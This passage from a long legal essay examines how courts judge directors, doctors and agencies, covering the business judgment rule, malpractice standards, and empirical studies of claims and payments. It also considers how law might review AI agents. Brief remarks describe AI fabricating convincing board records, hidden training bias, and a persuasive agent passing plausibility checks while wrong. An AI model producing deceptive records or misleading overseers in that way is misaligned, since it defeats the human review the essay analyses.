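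On August 26, 2026, the Court of Chancery found the safe harbors unavailable at this stage because the board was allegedly reckless and the shareholders' vote was allegedly uninformed. Although the court was willing to infer gross negligence from the alleged facts, it dismissed the claims against the five outside directors because the company's exculpation clause protected them from damages. Only the former chief executive and the executive chairman, who had his own ties to the buyer, remained as defendants.

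### When procedure is a good proxy for care

Process review assumes that careful boards leave different records from careless ones. Suppose a board can avoid an expected penalty L by showing the court a record of thorough deliberation. A careful board has done most of the work already and can produce the record at cost C. A careless board has to fake it at cost F. The record separates the two only if

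C < L < F

With invented values of C = 1, L = 4 and F = 6, only careful boards produce the record. If an AI system that can write convincing option analyses and minutes lowers F to 0.5, careless boards will produce one too, and the record will no longer help the court tell them apart. A board as careless as the one in Van Gorkom, which had no written summary of the deal, could now have a long one within minutes.

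Conflicts of interest have been easier for outsiders to detect because they usually leave evidence that the conflicted person doesn't control. In Dodiya, this evidence included family ties, share purchases and a $1.4 million consulting agreement that the executive chairman obtained on the day the board approved the merger. Courts can understand such evidence without being able to value a sweetener company.

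The 2025 amendments make some of these traces harder to use. They strengthen the presumption that a director of a listed company is independent if the board has found that he meets the stock exchange's criteria. One Whole Earth director had received more than $12 million through an executive relationship with the executive chairman, which ended in 2014, and the court still counted him as disinterested. SB 21 also limits shareholders' right to inspect company records before suing, in most cases to formal documents such as minutes and board papers, which are the records a board can most easily write with a lawsuit in mind. The Marchand plaintiff had used the inspection right to show that the minutes barely mentioned food safety.

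An AI agent's conflict of interest might exist only in its training, since it has no relatives or bank account. In *Fiduciary Duties and Business Judgment Rule 2.0 in the EU AI Act*, Montagnani and Passador (2026) imagine a director who secretly holds a stake in the supplier of an AI system that recommends companies to acquire. The system's training data subtly favors targets that would benefit the director. They propose that directors disclose any influence over, or benefit from, the AI systems their company uses, and check where those systems came from. Disclosure could reveal the director's stake but not a bias that nobody introduced deliberately.

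### Whether the rule transfers to other fiduciaries

Scholars have proposed versions of the business judgment rule for parents, politicians and friends. Velasco objects that the rule exists to benefit shareholders, who want directors to take risks and would be worse off if courts strictly enforced directors' duties. As evidence, he points out that shareholders approved exculpation clauses almost everywhere after Van Gorkom and have made no serious effort to repeal them. In most other relationships, the people owed fiduciary duties would want courts to enforce them. Friends and parents also have constant conflicts of interest, which is the main difficulty with treating them as fiduciaries. The rule wouldn't solve that problem, because it gives little protection to anyone with a conflict.

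The evidence about shareholders is weaker than it looks, because Delaware shareholders can vote on a charter amendment only if the board proposes it. The directors who benefit from exculpation therefore decide whether its repeal comes to a vote. Still, the explanation fits business well, and it suggests a test for AI agents, which is whether the people who bear the risk can diversify it and have agreed to it. Investors in a fund managed by an AI might accept deference for the same reasons as shareholders. But a patient cannot diversify across several treatments of the same illness, and a stranger harmed by the agent never agreed to the risk. The business judgment rule already does not shield a company from claims by customers injured by its products.

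The best reply to Velasco is that courts may have to defer because they cannot do better, whatever the beneficiaries would prefer. He concedes that judicial incompetence could justify deference outside business, but he worries that the argument has no obvious limit, since judges are experts only in law and would also have to defer to doctors and engineers. He suggests limiting it by showing that the problem is worse in some cases than in others. Cases involving more capable AI agents would be a natural candidate. However, this kind of deference gives beneficiaries nothing in return for the protection they lose, so it strengthens the case for controlling the agent by other means.

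### Decisions made with or by AI

Delaware requires directors to be human, so an AI system can influence a board's decisions only as an adviser or through delegation. The law protects directors who rely in good faith on their officers, or on outside experts whom the company chose with reasonable care. Langenbucher (2024) argues in *AI Judgment Rule(s)* that such rules assume a conversation between people. German courts make this explicit by requiring directors to check whether an expert's advice is plausible given their own knowledge.

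In Langenbucher's example, a board asks an AI system to predict the price the company's shares would fetch on the stock market. The prediction might depend on the chief executive's looks or the hours of sunshine. A director who suspects a spurious correlation could ask a human analyst for a causal explanation, but a black-box model offers none. Langenbucher concludes that AI fits neither the law's treatment of technical tools nor its treatment of experts. She suggests that scrutiny should depend on how far the decision is a business judgment and how much of it the board has handed over to the AI.

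Her example fits a statistical predictor better than it fits the AI agents of 2026, which will answer any question a director asks. The answers help only if they reflect the real basis of the advice and the director can tell good answers from bad. An agent that argues better than anyone on the board could pass every plausibility check even when it is wrong.

Directors may not be able to avoid the problem by ignoring AI. Helleringer and Möslein expect the duty to be informed to become a duty to use AI where it is accurate and affordable. They would limit that duty to questions on which past data are a useful guide. Predictions of an executive's performance, for instance, leave about 70 percent of the variation unexplained. They also cite experiments in which people tended to accept AI advice wholesale, especially on questions involving many numbers.

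Montagnani and Passador argue that courts have no basis for deferring to directors who can neither understand an AI system's output nor meaningfully question it, because courts defer to human judgment and such directors have not exercised any. They would apply the business judgment rule only where AI informs the directors' judgment rather than replacing it. Although the EU's AI Act doesn't regulate boards directly, they expect its requirements for documentation and human oversight to influence what courts demand of directors. They also warn that boards could come to document their oversight without exercising judgment.

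Their argument removes one reason for deference, that the directors understood the business better than the judge, but it does not make the judge any better at reviewing the decision. If experienced directors cannot evaluate an agent's advice on a merger, a court that knows less about the company probably cannot either, and it would still be judging in hindsight. A court could more easily ask the kind of question asked in Marchand, such as whether the board tested the agent, limited what it could do alone and had some way of learning about its mistakes. The court could recognize a board that had done none of this, but deciding whether the tests were good enough would again require expertise it lacks.

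## Professional custom as the standard of care in medicine

US courts protect corporate directors by declining to examine their decisions, but they do examine doctors' decisions. For most of the twentieth century, they did so by asking whether other doctors did the same thing, and they relied on doctors for the answer. In this way, they tried to avoid judging for themselves whether the treatment was good medicine.

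### Custom as evidence and custom as the rule

In ordinary negligence cases, an industry's usual practice is evidence of reasonable care, but a defendant who follows it can still lose. The classic authority is *The T. J. Hooper* (1932), in which the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled on the loss of two coal barges that sank off New Jersey in a gale in March 1928. The tugs towing them had no radio receivers and so missed weather warnings that should have sent them to shelter. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand held the tugs' owner liable because a whole industry can be slow to adopt a useful device. He wrote that courts "must in the end say what is required".

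A judge can understand why a ship needs a radio without knowing much about seamanship, but medicine is harder for outsiders to judge, and the law treated it differently. Peters (2024), in *Modernizing the Medical Malpractice Standard of Care*, explains that US doctors were subject to the ordinary negligence rule around 1900. As their social standing rose, they gained a special rule that made professional custom itself the legal standard. A patient had to find another doctor to testify about customary practice, and a doctor who had followed it was not negligent.

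Courts and scholars gave two reasons for this privilege. One was that lay jurors should not be able to condemn a practice that most doctors follow. The other was that doctors could be trusted to put patients' interests above their own income. Peters cites an Arizona decision that used the second reason to explain why doctors may set their own standard and automotive engineers may not.

The custom rule gives the jury an easier question. Jurors decide, for example, whether eye doctors usually test young patients for a rare eye disease, rather than whether they should, which takes medical knowledge to answer. Usual practice can still be hard to establish. Peters notes that experts often have no idea what fraction of their colleagues would have acted as the defendant did, and that one physician-lawyer thought finding out would take a national survey.

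The rule also weakens the incentive to improve, because a doctor who omits a useful precaution faces almost no risk of liability if the rest of the profession omits it too.

Radical mastectomy shows that a medical custom can be badly wrong. For much of the twentieth century, surgeons treated breast cancer by removing the breast together with the chest muscles and nearby lymph nodes. According to Peters, oncologists were so confident in the operation that they prevented clinical trials for decades. The trials eventually showed that women lived no longer after it than after less drastic surgery. A custom standard protected surgeons who performed the operation and put those who spared the muscles at legal risk. Expert witnesses were unlikely to expose the mistake because most of them also believed in the operation.

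Financial interests and fear of liability also shape medical custom. Peters cites a finding that doctors who own a laboratory or X-ray facility order its services far more often than other doctors. Satz and Vertinsky (2025), in *Customary Corruption*, argue that drug companies influence medical education, research and regulation, and through them the prescribing habits that courts use as the legal standard. Gibson (2008) describes a feedback loop in which doctors do somewhat more than the law requires, the extra care becomes customary, and courts come to require it. The loop starts with the same excessive caution that Craswell and Calfee found under uncertain standards, but in Gibson's account the standard rises along with the caution.

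### Overruling the profession

The most famous departure from custom is the Washington Supreme Court's *Helling v. Carey* (1974). Barbara Helling had seen the same eye doctors since 1959. One of them first tested her for glaucoma in 1968, when she was 32 and had lost most of her field of vision. Experts for both sides agreed that the profession did not routinely test patients under 40, because only about one in 25,000 of them had the disease. The court nonetheless declared the doctors negligent without sending the question to a jury. It quoted *The T. J. Hooper* and reasoned that the test was simple, harmless and relatively inexpensive.

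The judges never weighed the burden of testing everyone. Finding one patient like Helling would have meant testing about 25,000 people. If 2 percent of healthy patients had a misleadingly high reading (a hypothetical figure), about 500 people would have needed further tests for each case found. Universal testing may still have been worthwhile, but the judges did not show that it was, and they were ruling on a plaintiff who was already nearly blind. Three justices agreed with the result but thought it illogical for judges without medical training to call the doctors careless, and preferred to describe the liability as close to strict liability.

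Washington's legislature responded to *Helling* with a statute that measured doctors against the skill of others in their profession. In *Gates v. Jensen* (1979), the state supreme court nevertheless held that the *Helling* rule had survived. Another statute required the care of a "reasonably prudent" provider. In a later case, *Harris v. Groth*, the court read those words as adopting *Helling*, according to LexPlug's case brief.

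In the English case *Bolam* (1957), a psychiatric patient suffered fractures during electroconvulsive therapy given without a muscle relaxant, and doctors disagreed about whether to use one. The judge told the jury that a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion accepts the practice, even if another body rejects it. A defendant therefore doesn't need to show that most colleagues agree.

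The House of Lords added a limit in *Bolitho* (1997), a case about a two-year-old who suffered brain damage after doctors failed to attend to his breathing difficulties. Judges may reject expert opinion that cannot withstand logical analysis, for example because the experts never weighed the risks against the benefits. The Lords expected such rejections to be rare, and the child's family lost. A judge can apply the test with little medical knowledge, but it detects only bad reasoning, so an expert who reasons well from a false medical premise will probably pass. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, which publishes statements on how English law applies to new technology, addressed harm caused by AI. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) lists "Bolam still applies" first among its lessons for clinical negligence.

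Courts have taken more control over what doctors must tell patients. In *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972), a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., held that a doctor must disclose the risks a reasonable patient would consider significant, even if other doctors usually don't disclose them. Many US states follow this rule, and the UK Supreme Court adopted a similar one in *Montgomery* (2015). Nadine Montgomery, a small woman with diabetes, faced a 9 to 10 percent risk that her baby's shoulders would become stuck during birth. Her obstetrician did not mention it, partly because she believed that most women told of the risk would ask for a caesarean. Judges are as well placed as doctors to decide what a patient would want to know, although they still need doctors to tell them how large the risk was. In 2023 the UK Supreme Court held that *Bolam* governs which alternative treatments count as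 reasonable enough to mention, which leaves that medical judgment to the profession.

### From what doctors do to what they regard as competent

Many US states have moved away from custom without going as far as *Helling*. Peters counted twelve jurisdictions that had expressly rejected custom as the standard by 2000 and nine more that asked what a reasonable physician would do, together about 40 percent. According to a later memorandum, most states' model jury instructions used similar language. Satz and Vertinsky, who coded decided cases and statutes by hand, conclude that custom is still critical in most states and often decides the case. The two accounts differ partly because state law is muddled. Peters thinks a precise count is virtually impossible because courts that officially follow custom often let experts testify that care was unacceptable without saying how common it was.

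The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, professors and practicing lawyers, now has a volume on medical malpractice in its *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts*. Its Restatements are not binding, but US courts cite them constantly. Healthcare Perspectives Blog's *A new standard of care for medical liability* (2025) quotes the definition that the institute approved in May 2024, which requires care "regarded as competent among similar medical providers" in a comparable situation. A customary practice can now fall short of the standard if doctors themselves consider it obsolete. The patient still normally needs an expert witness. Following an authoritative guideline can support a doctor's defense, but departing from one cannot establish negligence. A comment in the draft calls *Helling* "anomalous".

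Peters, who advised the drafters, supports the change because customary treatment often lags behind the evidence. Fifteen years after a major study showed the value of controlling blood sugar closely, only one in four diabetic patients was getting the recommended number of tests each year. He also reports evidence that juries usually give doctors the benefit of the doubt. An early draft would have made custom the presumptive standard. The drafters dropped this after objections, mostly from patients' lawyers, but the comments still describe prevailing practice as usually competent. *A New Legal Standard for Medical Malpractice* (2025), published in JAMA, predicts that many courts will keep relying on prevailing practice.

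The new definition helps patients when doctors' usual practice falls short of what they know to be good care. It would have done little for mastectomy patients in 1950, when most surgeons regarded the operation as competent care. Like the custom rule, it depends on peers of comparable skill who are willing to testify against one another and whose beliefs are mostly right. The peers must also be independent enough that some will notice an error the others have missed.

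### Doctors who follow or reject AI advice

*Algorithmic Authority and the Clinical Standard of Care* (2026) points out that a doctor with access to an AI system could face a claim for following bad advice or for ignoring good advice. Under a custom standard, failing to use AI should not be negligent until most doctors use it. Few courts have had to rule on these questions. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the body that handles negligence claims for England's National Health Service has received its first claims naming AI as a possible factor.

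Most of the evidence therefore comes from experiments. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, gave participants a case in which chemotherapy harmed a woman with ovarian cancer. Each participant read one of four versions, in which the hospital's AI system recommended either the standard dose or a nonstandard one, and the doctor either followed or rejected the recommendation. Lay participants imagined themselves as jurors, and doctors imagined themselves as medical experts, whose opinions often decide malpractice cases in Germany. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how far they agreed that other reasonably careful practitioners could have made the same decision.

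| Dose the doctor gave | AI's advice | 1,202 US adults | 248 German doctors | 1,358 German adults |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | Same dose | 5.45 | 6.03 | 5.24 |
| Nonstandard | Same dose | 5.16 | 6.07 | 4.80 |
| Standard | Other dose | 5.03 | 5.79 | 4.94 |
| Nonstandard | Other dose | 4.74 | 5.31 | 4.73 |

(The paper prints 6.07 as 60.07, an obvious misprint.)

Among US adults, the AI's agreement counted for at least as much as custom. It raised the average rating by about 0.4 points whichever dose the doctor gave, while giving the standard dose raised it by about 0.3. German adults gave more weight to custom than to the AI's agreement. German doctors rated the decisions more leniently overall, and the standard dose made no significant difference to their ratings, though their sample was small. The participants heard no testimony or argument, and they answered in 2023 and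 2024, when AI systems were much weaker, so their ratings may not predict a verdict today.

Radiology experiments have found larger effects. In one hypothetical case, a radiologist missed bleeding in a patient's brain. When an AI system had also missed it, half of the mock jurors sided with the patient, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). The share fell to a third when jurors also learned how often the system's negative results were wrong.

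Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a follow-up with 282 participants in which the AI had correctly flagged the scan. Nearly 75 percent found that the radiologist had breached the duty of care if he read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result, compared with 53 percent if he had also read it beforehand. The diagnosis and the injury were the same in both cases. Some leniency for double reading may be justified, since a first reading without the AI's result is a real precaution, but a hospital could also adopt the practice mainly to impress jurors.

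In the theoretical model of *AI Model Design and Physician Liability* (2026), the effect of liability on doctors' use of AI depends on how much liability they face. At intermediate levels, they may use AI too little because they worry about being sued. At high levels, they may use it too much because the threat of liability leads the developer to make the system more accurate.

### AI systems as one another's peers

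If an AI agent makes a medical decision itself, a court must decide whom to compare it with. US agency law requires the care "normally exercised by agents in similar circumstances", and Kolt considers how this would apply to AI agents. Under this standard, specialized medical agents would have to meet a higher bar than general-purpose ones, which Kolt worries could discourage the best-resourced developers from building specialized agents.

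Several other capable AI models could supply the comparison by reviewing the same patient's records and reporting what they would have done, at far lower cost than human experts. But their agreement would be weak evidence if they tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared hundreds of models and found substantial agreement even when both models in a pair were wrong. Agreement was higher among models from the same developer and among more accurate models. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models which failed a legal question chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, below the best single model's 90.5 percent, although at least one model was right on 98.4 percent.

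Human experts share errors too, as the surgeons did, and neither paper measured whether AI systems do so more often. But the results cast doubt on whether a court could get independent testimony by consulting more models. A *Bolam* defense would be especially easy to abuse, because a developer might need to find only a few respectable systems that make the same mistake as its system.

Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, suggest asking whether an AI system performed at least as well as a human would have in the same situation. They note that judges normally put themselves in the defendant's position, which a judge cannot do with an AI, and that a human benchmark would keep the testimony of human peers useful. This test seems workable for systems near human ability, but it could excuse a more capable agent for avoidable harm that a human would also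 have caused. And if the agent chose a treatment that no doctor would have considered, doctors might not be able to tell whether the choice was brilliant or reckless.

*Reasonable AI* (Diamantis, 2025) agrees that a human standard is too low for many tasks, and adds that there are often too few comparable algorithms to base a standard on them alone. It would call an AI negligent if its injury rate exceeds the average rate for humans and AI systems combined. Suppose doctors injure 10 of every 1,000 patients, AI systems injure 4, and doctors treat 80 percent of patients. The limit is then 8.8 injuries per 1,000 patients, and it falls to 5.2 once AI systems treat 80 percent. A court could apply this rule without understanding any individual treatment, but it would need many comparable cases and a fair way to adjust for how sick the patients were. The rule also cannot be applied to a decision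 that an agent makes only once.

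## How accurately malpractice litigation separates negligent from careful treatment

The best measurements of how well courts judge experts come from medicine. In thousands of cases, researchers have given patients' files to doctors with no stake in the dispute and compared their opinions with the legal result. Before an injured patient is paid, the patient has to make a claim, and an insurer or a jury has to decide that the claim deserves money. Much of the disagreement about malpractice law comes from treating these two steps as one.

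### Which injuries lead to claims

Researchers in the Harvard Medical Practice Study took a random sample of 31,429 patients hospitalized in New York State in 1984, searched their hospital records for injuries caused by treatment, and matched the patients to statewide data on malpractice claims. Localio, Lawthers and Brennan (1991) report 47 claims among the 30,195 records that researchers found on their first visits to the hospitals. Reviewers identified 280 patients injured by negligence. Only 8 of them filed a claim, or 1.53 percent after weighting the sample to represent the state.

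New York in the 1980s was unusually litigious, so Studdert, Thomas and colleagues (2000), in *Negligent Care and Malpractice Claiming Behavior in Utah and Colorado*, repeated the New York study with 14,700 records from 1992. They found 161 negligent injuries, and 97 percent of those patients did not sue. They estimated the chance of a claim at only 3.8 percent even when the injury caused significant or major disability.

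In Colorado, the negligently injured patients who did not sue were 60 years old on average, compared with 41 for patients who sued. They were also more likely to have public insurance for the elderly or the poor. Legal fees may explain part of this. US malpractice lawyers usually take a share of the award, and lost earnings make up much of an award, so a retired patient with a good case may not find a lawyer willing to take it.

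Of the 18 claims that patients filed in the Utah and Colorado sample, 14 involved no negligence that the reviewers could find, and 10 involved no treatment injury at all. Mello and Hemenway (2004), in *Medical malpractice as an epidemiological problem*, compare this with screening for a rare disease, where even a good test produces mostly false positives because so few people are ill. In Utah and Colorado, 4 of the 161 negligently injured patients filed a claim (2.5 percent), compared with 14 of the other 14,539 patients (0.1 percent). Negligently injured patients were therefore about 26 times as likely to file a claim, but most claims came from the other patients because there were so many more of them.

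Claiming appears less closely related to negligence among injured patients. Of the 426 patients injured without negligence, 4 claimed, or just under 1 percent. Patients injured by negligence were thus between two and three times as likely to claim, though with so few claims the true ratio could be quite different.

In *Reconsidering the Harvard Medical Practice Study Conclusions*, Baker (2005) accepts the Harvard study's finding that most victims of negligence never file a claim, which several kinds of research confirm. Baker thinks the study's other finding, that most claims are baseless, rests on very little evidence. A hospital record may not show a mistake made earlier in a doctor's office, such as a missed cancer. Reviewers found clear negligence in only 8 of the 47 New York claims (17 percent). But Baker points out that the Harvard team itself calculated that the share would rise to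 about half if 17 doubtful claims, including some on which the reviewers had disagreed, turned out to involve negligence.

### Which claims lead to payment

*Claims, Errors, and Compensation Payments in Medical Malpractice Litigation* (Studdert, Mello and colleagues, 2006) is the largest study of whether malpractice claims are paid according to their merit. Doctors in the relevant specialties reviewed 1,452 closed claims from five US insurers, spending an average of 1.6 hours on each file. They judged whether medical error had caused the injury and rated their confidence from 1 to 6. Insurers had paid 653 of the 889 claims that involved error (73 percent) and had not paid 370 of the 515 that involved an injury but no error (72 percent). The share of claims paid rose steadily with the reviewers' confidence that error had caused the injury.

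| Reviewer's view of the evidence of error | Share of claims paid |
| --- | --- |
| Little or none | 19% |
| Slight to modest | 32% |
| Close call, probably no error | 52% |
| Close call, probably error | 61% |
| Moderate to strong | 72% |
| Virtually certain | 84% |

Payments averaged $521,560 when there was an error and $313,205 when there was none. Claims that involved an error but received nothing were more common (16 percent of all claims) than claims that received money without an error (about 10 percent).

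This sorting was slow and expensive. The average claim closed five years after the injury, and one in three took six years or more. By then, a court would often be judging an AI model that its developer had already replaced. Administrative expenses, mainly defense costs and the fees of patients' lawyers, came to 54 cents for every dollar of compensation. Because patients paid their lawyers out of the compensation, the overhead was about 83 cents for every dollar a patient kept, close to the estimates that Shavell cites for the legal system as a whole. Claims that involved errors, rather than baseless claims, accounted for 78 percent of the administrative costs.

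Only 15 percent of the claims ended in a verdict, so these figures mostly describe settlements. Peters (2007), in *The Fairness of Malpractice Settlements*, explains that insurers have a strong reason to assess claims accurately and use informal peer review to do it. Both sides get independent opinions on the patient's chance of winning and multiply that chance by the likely damages. The malpractice system's accuracy therefore comes partly from doctors who sort the claims before any judge or juror sees them.

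Peters reviewed more than a dozen studies of settlements and found a similar pattern in nearly all of them. Insurers paid something in 10 to 20 percent of weak cases, 40 to 65 percent of toss-ups and 85 to 90 percent of strong cases. He cites a 1992 study in which Taragin and colleagues concluded that payment depended mainly on whether the doctor's care was defensible, not on how badly the patient was hurt. That study covered a single New Jersey insurer and used the insurer's own view of whether a claim was defensible, so the result partly reflects the insurer acting on its own assessments.

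Peters argues that defendants fare better than patients in malpractice settlement negotiations. A fair settlement of a case with even odds would pay half the damages, so every patient would receive something if all such cases settled on those terms. Instead, 35 to 60 percent of these patients receive nothing, and the rest accept a discount.

### The study that found negligence did not matter

The main evidence that malpractice litigation separates negligent from careful treatment poorly comes from a follow-up to the Harvard study. Brennan, Sox and Burstin (1996), in *Relation between negligent adverse events and the outcomes of medical-malpractice litigation*, tracked 51 New York claims for ten years. Patients received payment in 10 of 24 cases without a treatment injury, in 6 of 13 with an injury but no negligence, and in 5 of 9 with negligence. The severity of the patient's disability,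 rather than negligence, predicted payment.

If this result were typical, malpractice law would work more like disability insurance than like a test of care. But two more payments among the nine negligent cases would have raised the payment rate from 56 to 78 percent, above the rate in the 2006 study. Peters adds that the researchers classed a case as not negligent when the two reviewers split evenly, so the weak claims included toss-ups. They also counted token settlements, such as forgiving an unpaid bill, as wins for the patient. The 2006 study, which covered 1,452 claims, deserves much more weight.

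Even so, the severity of an injury probably has some improper influence on the outcome. The Center for Court Innovation examined malpractice cases in three New York City counties between 2002 and 2010 and found that injury severity was strongly related to both the outcome and the size of the award. A worse injury should increase the award, but it is not by itself a reason to find a doctor negligent. The presiding judge also influenced how a case unfolded.

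### Juries and physician reviewers

Juries decide few claims, but settlements depend on what lawyers expect a jury to do. Peters's *Doctors & Juries* brings together three decades of research comparing verdicts with the opinions of independent medical reviewers. According to ABA Journal's *Opening Statements*, he found that patients won about 50 percent of trials when the reviewers rated the evidence of negligence as strong, 20 to 30 percent when it was unclear, and 10 to 20 percent when it was weak. In the 2006 study, patients similarly won 43 percent of the tried claims that involved error and 9 percent of those that did not.

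Juries seldom find against careful doctors, contrary to what many doctors believe, but they find for about half of those whom reviewers consider careless. Selection may explain some of these verdicts, because insurers settle most strong claims and the ones they contest may have weaknesses that are hard to see in the file.

Peters's less comforting explanation is that defendants and their hired experts are better than patients and theirs at persuading juries to reach verdicts that independent reviewers would reject. Defendants also tend to have more experienced lawyers and easier access to expert witnesses. If this explains even part of the gap between verdicts and reviewers' judgments, a difference in resources between two groups of human professionals is enough to shift verdicts.

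### The measured rates in the deterrence formula

These results can replace the invented error rates in the earlier example, where a precaution lowers the chance of a harm of 100 from 10 to 2 percent. The 2006 study suggests that a careless defendant who faces a claim pays with probability q1 = 0.73 and a careful one with probability q0 = 0.28. The most a defendant would spend on the precaution is then

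(0.10 × 0.73 − 0.02 × 0.28) × 100 ≈ 6.7

This incentive is a little smaller than the 7.6 created by the imaginary court that was right 80 percent of the time. But the figure holds only if every injury leads to a claim. If only 3 percent do, the incentive to take a precaution worth 8 is about 0.2.

| Source of the error rates | q1 | q0 | Incentive if every injury leads to a claim | Incentive if 3% do |
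| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Studdert and colleagues (2006), all claims | 0.73 | 0.28 | 6.7 | 0.20 |
| Studdert and colleagues (2006), verdicts only | 0.43 | 0.09 | 4.1 | 0.12 |
| Brennan, Sox and Burstin (1996) | 0.56 | 0.43 | 4.7 | 0.14 |

The calculation is only illustrative. It combines hospital patients in Utah and Colorado with the files of five insurers from other years and places, and those files contained an unusually large share of severe injuries and paid claims. *Emergency Department and Urgent Care Medical Malpractice Claims 2001–15* (Wong, Parikh and colleagues, 2021) reports that 65.9 percent of a larger set of claims were dropped, withdrawn or dismissed without payment. The calculation also assumes that careful and careless doctors are equally likely to face a claim after an injury. Using the separate claim rates from Utah and Colorado gives 0.18 instead of 0.20, which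 makes no practical difference.

The choice between the optimistic and pessimistic studies changes the incentive by less than half, whereas patients' failure to make claims removes 97 percent of it. For deterrence, the small share of victims who bring claims therefore matters far more than how accurately the system handles those claims, which researchers and politicians have argued about for decades. Many victims probably do not know that a mistake harmed them. A patient who gets worse after treatment often cannot tell whether the illness or the doctor was responsible, and the 2006 study suggests that even patients' lawyers often find out only after starting a claim and consulting experts.

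In the formula, the doctor also pays the whole award, but most doctors carry insurance. Insured doctors still lose time and reputation and endure a stressful dispute. Careful doctors suffer these harms too, because even those who win spend years being sued.

### How good the yardstick is

All these error rates measure how often litigation disagrees with medical reviewers, who don't always agree with each other. In the 2006 study, a second doctor reviewed about a tenth of the files without seeing the first review. The researchers measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 when two people agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.63 for whether an error had occurred. Agreement was good for surgery (0.80) but much worse for missed or delayed diagnoses (0.42), where the doctors had to judge what a colleague should have noticed.

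The Harvard researchers originally reported that their reviewers agreed about negligence 93 percent of the time. Baker recalculates this as 73 percent, because the higher figure included cases in which both teams of reviewers had found no treatment injury and so had never considered negligence. Peters cites research in which physicians diagnosing illness disagreed 23 to 34 percent of the time, with similar rates for scientists reviewing papers and for judges. By that standard, a legal system that disagrees with reviewers about a quarter of the time does about as well as another panel of experts would.

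Random mistakes by reviewers make litigation look less accurate than it is. With the mix of claims in the 2006 study, a kappa of 0.63 means two reviewers agreed on roughly 83 percent of claims. If they made mistakes independently, each was right about 90 percent of the time. Litigation matched the reviewers' view in 73 percent of claims, so its true accuracy would be about 78 percent. Random reviewer mistakes therefore explain only a small part of the disagreement.

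Other biases could matter more. The reviewers in the 2006 study knew how each claim had ended, because the researchers could not remove this information from the files. They were told to ignore it, but if a payment made them more likely to see an error, the study overstates how well litigation separates good care from bad. They also knew how badly each patient had been hurt, and the severity of the injury strongly affected the anesthesiologists' ratings in the experiment by Caplan and colleagues. Doctors' reluctance to condemn colleagues creates a bias in the opposite direction. Peters describes research in which doctors read about cases that a panel of senior physicians had judged clearly negligent, and only 30 percent said the patients should receive compensation.

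A stronger objection is that reviewers and defendants have the same training. Reviewers who shared surgeons' belief in radical mastectomy, for example, would have recorded an unpaid claim over it as a correct result. If claims concerned an AI agent more capable than any available reviewer, insurers could not rely on human peers to sort them, and researchers could not use human reviewers to discover that the sorting had failed.

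### Whether liability makes care safer

Deterrence can also be tested directly, by checking whether patients fare better where doctors face more liability. In *Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality*, Mello, Frakes and colleagues (2020) reviewed 37 studies, most of which found no association. Of 20 studies of deaths outside obstetrics, 15 found no evidence of a link with liability and 5 found limited evidence. None of the 7 studies of readmissions and avoidable hospital stays found a link. Results were more mixed in obstetrics, where 7 of 16 studies found limited evidence of an association.

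*Malpractice Liability and Quality of Care* (Sage and Underhill, 2020), an editorial published with the review, calls the review's answer convincing but points out that many of the underlying studies cannot separate cause from effect. In 21 of the 37 studies, the measure of liability included the number or cost of claims, or the price of insurance. Bad care increases all of these, which could hide a benefit from liability. The review also grouped these studies with studies of minor changes in state law that few doctors may have noticed, which may have pushed the overall result toward finding no effect.

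Changes in the law provide better evidence, because a state's new limit on lawsuits is less likely to result from the quality of its hospitals. Many states have capped awards for pain and suffering. In *The deterrent effect of tort law*, Zabinski and Black (2022) compared five states that adopted caps between 2003 and 2005 with states that did not, and found more preventable injuries in hospitals after the caps. The working paper's abstract, reproduced in Public Citizen's *The relationship between medical-malpractice caps, patient safety, and tort law*, reported that patient safety generally fell. Zabinski's firm summarizes the published article more narrowly, mentioning increases in certain non-fatal events.

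That result is in the minority in the most recent survey, Courtemanche and Garuccio's *How Does Tort Reform Affect Health Care Delivery?* (2026), which examined more than 100 findings on laws that limit malpractice suits. They conclude that caps on pain-and-suffering damages reduce malpractice risk and the overall use of health care without generally making patients worse off. They list Zabinski and Black among the exceptions, along with a 2012 study that found more deaths from medical and surgical complications. A hospital association funded their work, though they report the unfavorable findings too. They warn that a null result may mean only that a study was too imprecise to detect an effect.

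Active-duty patients treated on a US military base cannot sue their doctors for malpractice, so their care is close to an experiment with no liability. According to Courtemanche and Garuccio, Frakes and Gruber found that this immunity reduced diagnostic procedures and hospital spending. In a separate study of childbirth, they found no evidence that the immunity affected the health outcomes they measured.

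An incentive of 0.2 for a precaution worth 8 would fit a finding of little effect on safety, but it would not explain why doctors do less when liability falls. Doctors seem to fear lawsuits more than the expected cost warrants. Sage and Underhill note that doctors' beliefs about liability come largely from rumor, insurance premiums and political campaigns. The extra tests and procedures also fit the earlier models of excessive caution and visible effort. An extra scan leaves a record the defense can use, but thinking harder about a diagnosis may not.

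The most encouraging evidence comes from states that began to hold doctors to higher clinical standards. In *Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality?*, Frakes and Jena (2016) found signs that treatment improved when states made this change. Courtemanche and Garuccio report that the gains appeared in areas where care had been poor, with no detectable change elsewhere. Frakes and Jena found no decline in quality after states capped damages. A clear requirement for better practice may therefore improve care more than a larger penalty would, but a court can set that requirement only if someone already knows what better practice is.

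## How courts review agencies' scientific predictions

Federal agencies in the US decide how much lead gasoline may contain and whether a nuclear plant may operate. Their decisions rest on predictions that judges cannot check, and people who object can challenge the decisions in court. Judges have some advantages in these cases that they lack in suits against directors and doctors. The challenge usually comes before anyone knows whether the prediction was right, so judges have little hindsight to sway them. An agency that loses normally has to reconsider its decision but pays no damages, so a wrong ruling does it less harm. The agency must also publish its reasons when it acts, and the court examines those reasons.

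### The record and the reasons

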